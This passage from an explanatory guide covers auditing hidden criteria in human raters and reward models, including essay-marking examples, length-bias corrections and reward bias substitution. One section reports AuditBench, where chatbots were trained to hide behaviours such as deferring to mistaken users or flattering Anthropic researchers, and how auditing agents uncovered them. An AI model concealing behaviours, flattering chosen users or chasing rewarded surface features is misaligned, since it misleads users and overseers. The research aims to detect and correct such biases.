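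An auditor who knows none of this asks the teachers for their criteria, and all twenty name argument and evidence. The teachers then mark the same 60 essays, 15 of them twice, while outside experts score each essay's argument and evidence. For each teacher, the auditor regresses the marks on the experts' scores and the word counts. All twenty turn out to reward length. Nobody recorded vocabulary, so the regressions can't show its effect directly. Pupils who write formally also tend to cite more evidence, and eight teachers seem to put too much weight on evidence.

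Comparing the teachers with one another gives the opposite result. They all reward length equally, so length causes no disagreement. But eight teachers repeatedly give some essays higher marks than the other twelve do, and the auditor notices the formal vocabulary when reading those essays.

A search through the 6,000 original marks finds both features. It also finds that essays mentioning a novel get higher marks, but only because formal writers mention novels more often.

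The auditor then edits essays. Adding 100 empty words raises the score the model gives by 2 points, and so does replacing plain words with formal ones. Adding a reference to a novel doesn't change the score. When teachers mark the edited essays, the eight give 5 extra points for formal words and the twelve give none.

Finally, the auditor looks at how the pupils did in an oral exam a year later, in which examiners who had never seen the essays graded how well the pupils argued. The teachers had given a difference in length 40% as much weight as an equally large difference in argument. Judging by a regression on the exam results, length deserves only 10% as much weight as argument, and vocabulary deserves none.

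| Test | Length | Formal vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Stated against revealed criteria | Found in all twenty teachers | Missed, and mistaken for extra weight on evidence |
| Rater disagreement | Missed | Found in eight teachers |
| Open-ended search | Found | Found, along with a false lead |
| Counterfactual audit | Confirmed once named | Confirmed once named |
| Outcome test | Deserves a quarter of its weight | Deserves no weight |

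### An order of work

1. **Write down the stated criteria and choose the later result.** People can adjust both to fit what they find. Results may also take a year to arrive, so the auditor should start collecting them now.
2. **Save the raw decisions with the evaluators' identities.** Quality checks may remove the very people whose disagreement would reveal a criterion.
3. **Search the decisions and examine the disagreements.** These two tests produce names for features, which the remaining tests need. The search can use existing records.
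4. **Estimate each evaluator's weights.** The regression can now include the features found in step 3, so it is less likely to credit their effects to a stated criterion.
5. **Edit cases, and give the same pairs to the model and to people.** This removes false leads and shows whether the model copied a preference or acquired it elsewhere.
6. **Run the outcome test on the features that remain.** It comes last because it decides what to do about a criterion, and there is no point in deciding that for one nobody uses.

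An auditor who can run only one test on a finished model should choose the counterfactual audit because it requires neither the training data nor the evaluators, although it will miss any feature that nobody thinks to test.

### When two tests conflict

Many apparent conflicts between test results arise because the tests measured different things. In the example, the search detected a length criterion but the comparison of teachers did not, as one would expect if all the teachers shared it.

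If the results still seem to conflict, the auditor should compare their margins of error. A significant effect in the model and a non-significant one in people may be the same size.

A real conflict between the tests often means that the feature occurs alongside something else that affects marks. Suppose a regression on the original essays estimates that 100 extra words add 3 points, but adding 100 empty words raises marks by only 2. Longer essays may contain examples that the experts' scores missed, and the teachers were right to reward those. The edited essays better measure the effect of length itself, provided the edits change only length. Padding can also make an essay tedious, which hides part of the effect. The auditor can check for this by cutting empty words from long essays, which should lower marks by about as much as padding raises them.

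If an audit shows that a criterion affects decisions and an outcome test shows that it predicts success, the institution still has to decide whether the criterion is acceptable.

### How often auditors find a planted bias

Nobody knows all the criteria in a real model, so we can't tell what share of them an audit found. Researchers therefore plant a bias and see whether auditors can find it. Some of the methods described earlier have passed small tests of this kind. Findeis and colleagues, for example, used only 30 pairs per dataset to recover rules close to the ones they had planted.

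Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted biases in the labels. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second experiment, they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. To find the reversed labels, they used *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training example raises or lowers a model's error on a small trusted set. For the length bias, the trusted set contained pairs in which the better answer was also concise. A label that makes the reward model worse on those pairs may have been reversed.

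The method ranked a reversed label as more suspicious than an ordinary one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for simpler statistical detectors. It also caught more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms. It worked with as few as 50 trusted pairs, but its success rate at this ranking fell to 62% when the pairs came from a different dataset.

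Even 80% leaves many false alarms, because biased labels are rare. A detector of about this quality might flag 70% of the reversed labels and 25% of the others. That would be about 690 reversed labels among 4,200 flagged, or one in six. The most suspicious labels are wrong more often. In the original data, with no labels reversed, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But they judged 38 of those 100 most suspicious labels to be right, so someone should reread flagged labels before changing them.

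The method needs a trusted set aimed at a particular bias, so the auditor must already suspect that bias. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in which the auditor had no hint. They trained each of 56 versions of a chatbot to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

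| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the chatbot had to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, chatbots trained on documents describing their behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, chatbots trained on examples of the behaviour and then trained more strongly to conceal it. A model that copies evaluators also learns from examples, but normally nobody trains it to hide what it learned.

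The behaviours the agent found depended on its tools. It identified deference to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 of 64 with the conversation summaries, even though the summaries lowered its overall success rate. Another chatbot gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, which the agent rarely discovered through ordinary chat. When the agent made the chatbot write the user's messages, the chatbot invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions. An unstated criterion that applies only to certain people could be just as easy to miss in ordinary chat.

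Tools that examined the chatbots' internal activity helped the agent with some of the easier chatbots, but on average made it less successful on those with stronger concealment training. The agent also overlooked good evidence. Some summaries described a chatbot growing increasingly enthusiastic, and the agent took this for sycophancy. The agent was a small model that its developer has since replaced, so newer agents may do better.

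Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise of this kind in which three of four human teams found a chatbot's hidden objective. Its makers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate. *Diff Mining* (2026) later examined the same chatbot by comparing its predictions before and after training to find words that had become more likely. With Spanish or multilingual text, colour words stood out, which matched a planted belief that reward models favour them in Spanish answers. Other text exposed other beliefs, so an auditor using this method should try material from every setting in which the model will work.

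### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on where a criterion came from and how much weight it deserves.

**Rewriting the instructions** takes little effort and works best when evaluators have misunderstood what to judge. If the eight teachers regard formal vocabulary as part of a good argument, the district can tell them not to count it. It can test the new wording by giving it to half of them and having everyone mark the same essays. New instructions won't help much if evaluators are already trying to follow the existing ones, like the crowdworkers who missed errors in confident answers. New instructions also change only future labels.

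**Collecting slower or better-informed judgments** suits criteria that come from haste or ignorance. Teachers who skim forty essays in an evening may use length as a shortcut, and giving them fewer essays might help. The film experiments offer some support for slowing people down, but slower judgments will not remove a preference that people hold on reflection. Evaluators can also learn from experts. In a simulation without real raters, Min and colleagues modeled a novice who gave the wrong weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They adjusted those weights using influence functions and an expert's labels, and the novice's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%.

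**Relabelling** suits a bias that a small set of labels can explain, such as the votes against refusals on LMArena. It keeps the rest of the data but replaces the evaluators' judgment with the relabeller's. Min and colleagues found that reversing suspicious labels made a retrained reward model more accurate on the trusted sets. They had also used those sets to choose which labels to reverse, so some improvement was likely.

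**Adding contrastive examples** is suitable when a model rewards something people don't. The auditor should first check that people don't share the preference, as the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues show. Suspected biases can be found with little data, since He and colleagues identified six from explanations of 50 pairs.

**Adjusting the scores afterwards** is quick and reversible, and it allows a partial correction when a criterion deserves some weight. The district could subtract 1.5 points per 100 words and leave the 0.5 that the exam results support.

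**Training on another target** suits cases where all evaluators share a criterion that has no value. The district could train the model on the experts' scores for argument and evidence instead of the teachers' scores. This removes the teachers' habits from the training target, but it also discards whatever expertise they had, and the experts may have habits of their own.

If the bias came from the base model, as Christian and colleagues found for some values, correcting the raters doesn't address the cause. Developers can instead start from a different base model or collect more preference data, though more data may reduce the bias without eliminating it.

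### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues show that adjusting scores can do harm, even though it seems the safest of these remedies because it leaves the model and its data unchanged. In the length experiment described earlier, they trained four copies of the language model at each penalty level, measured in points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Points subtracted per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Average stated confidence | Open trivia questions answered correctly | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly |
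|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success and missed the damage shown in the other two columns. Lamparth and colleagues call this failure *reward bias substitution*. A correction weakens one bias, but training then pushes the language model towards another feature that the reward model scores highly, without improving real quality.

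They explain it by distinguishing two sets of answers. Developers measure a bias on a fixed set of test answers, but training changes which answers the language model writes. In the simplest case, the features follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If a correction removes a weight of w on length, the trained model's answers change as follows:

change in confidence = −β·w·Cov(length, confidence)

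change in quality = −β·w·Cov(length, quality)

As before, β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. The covariances describe the answers that the language model gave before this training. If its longer answers contained more hedges, the reward for length had been holding confidence down, and removing that reward lets confidence rise. Suppose β and w are both 1:

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
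|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test answers can be identical in all four rows, because only the language model differs. Any score computed from the test answers will then be identical too. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this holds for every such benchmark, even one that includes the true quality of each test answer, so adding more test answers or features doesn't help. A developer can distinguish the four results by measuring quality and the other features in the trained language model's answers.

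The proof shows that a benchmark can fail in this way but doesn't establish how often it does. The training experiment used one reward model, one language model and one set of prompts. Accuracy at the highest penalty was 41%, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52%. The researchers fixed the size of the penalty in advance instead of matching it to the reward model's length bias, so it may have been too strong. They also didn't test whether the reward for confidence caused the errors, or whether the penalised model declined to answer more often.

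Sycophancy did not change significantly in the experiment, but there is reason to watch for it because pressure for short answers could favour ones that side with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the chatbot and the prompt, they found that answers siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

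They also retested two published corrections for length bias, having five reward models each pick the best of 64 answers to every question. The first correction estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all the answers to a set of general questions, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But some questions need longer answers than others, and a reward model only chooses between answers to the same question. Among answers to the same question, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three reward models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. On mathematics problems, the share of one reward model's choices that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

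The second correction, Fein and colleagues' method, removes a pattern of internal activity. It weakened the correlation within questions for all five reward models. Four of them then chose better answers to the general questions, and the fifth chose worse ones.

None of the 30 published studies of such corrections reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that answers had improved but did not show whether other features had changed. None measured confidence in the trained model's answers.

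### Editing a reward model from the inside

A newer method also works inside the reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the last step, in which the reward model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a list of weights and adds up the results. The method has three stages:

1. **Learn what each feature looks like inside the model.** The developer names features such as length and confidence. The software learns which internal numbers change with each, using natural differences between answers and deliberate rewrites. It separates out changes that all the rewrites share, so that a rewriter's habits don't pass for length.
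2. **Prepare an edit for each feature.** If w is the list of weights and C is the pattern of numbers that goes with the feature, the new weights are w − λ·(w·C / C·C)·C. The strength λ is the one that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a set amount.
3. **Choose edits for each new dataset.** The software ranks the features by how strongly scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It doesn't need to know which answers people preferred.

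Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, with weights 2 and 1, and an extra 100 words raises both numbers by 1. The extra words then add 3 points to the score. A full edit (λ = 1) subtracts 1.5 from each weight, leaving 0.5 and −0.5, so the extra words no longer change the score. But a useful feature that raises only the second number by 1 used to add 1 point and now subtracts half a point. This is why the second stage limits the loss of accuracy.

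Liu and colleagues tested the method on five reward models. Combining several edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on one test of resistance to superficial features, by 18.0 points on a second test, and by 6.9 on a third. It also beat two methods that retrain the reward model. On the second test, three of the five edited models still chose the wrong answer more than half the time.

These tests concentrate on cases where the bias leads to the wrong answer, so an overcorrection can also raise the score. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) subtracted the length trend from one reward model's scores. The model's accuracy rose from 50% to 80% where the better answer had the plainer style but fell from 88% to 60% where it had the more attractive style, and overall accuracy did not change. Their own method,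 which holds fewer than 2% of a model's internal units at typical values, avoided this loss but changed the same model's accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

Liu and colleagues went beyond benchmarks by using one edited reward model to select answers and to train language models. Another AI model rated the resulting answers less wordy, less sycophantic and about as good. This is the right kind of evidence, but a developer who adopts the method should also test confidence and factual accuracy, which got worse in the length experiment. The method can correct only features that someone has named, so developers still need to search for others.

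### The check to repeat after any correction

The following check draws on the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues. A developer should run it after every correction, including new instructions and new labels.

1. Before making the correction, list other features that might change. For a chatbot, these should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
2. Train the same language model with the old and the new reward model, or have each reward model pick the best of many answers to the same questions.
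3. Compare the resulting answers on the corrected feature, on every other listed feature and on quality. The measure of quality should not come from the reward model or from a judge that follows the same rubric.
4. Repeat the comparison with a language model from a different developer, because the result depends on the model's starting habits.
5. Compare the spread of the scores before and after. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but halves the pressure that training applies.
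6. If quality has fallen, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.
7. Repeat the counterfactual audit on the corrected model with cases that favour each side of the feature, since a preference for long answers may have become a preference for short ones.

A model that only scores people's work needs a slightly different version of this test. The district can compare the essays that the old and new models place in the top tenth. If 40% of the old model's top essays use formal vocabulary and 55% of the new model's do, the length correction has increased the influence of a criterion that should have none. The district should repeat the comparison a year later, because pupils who learn that length no longer earns marks may change how they write.
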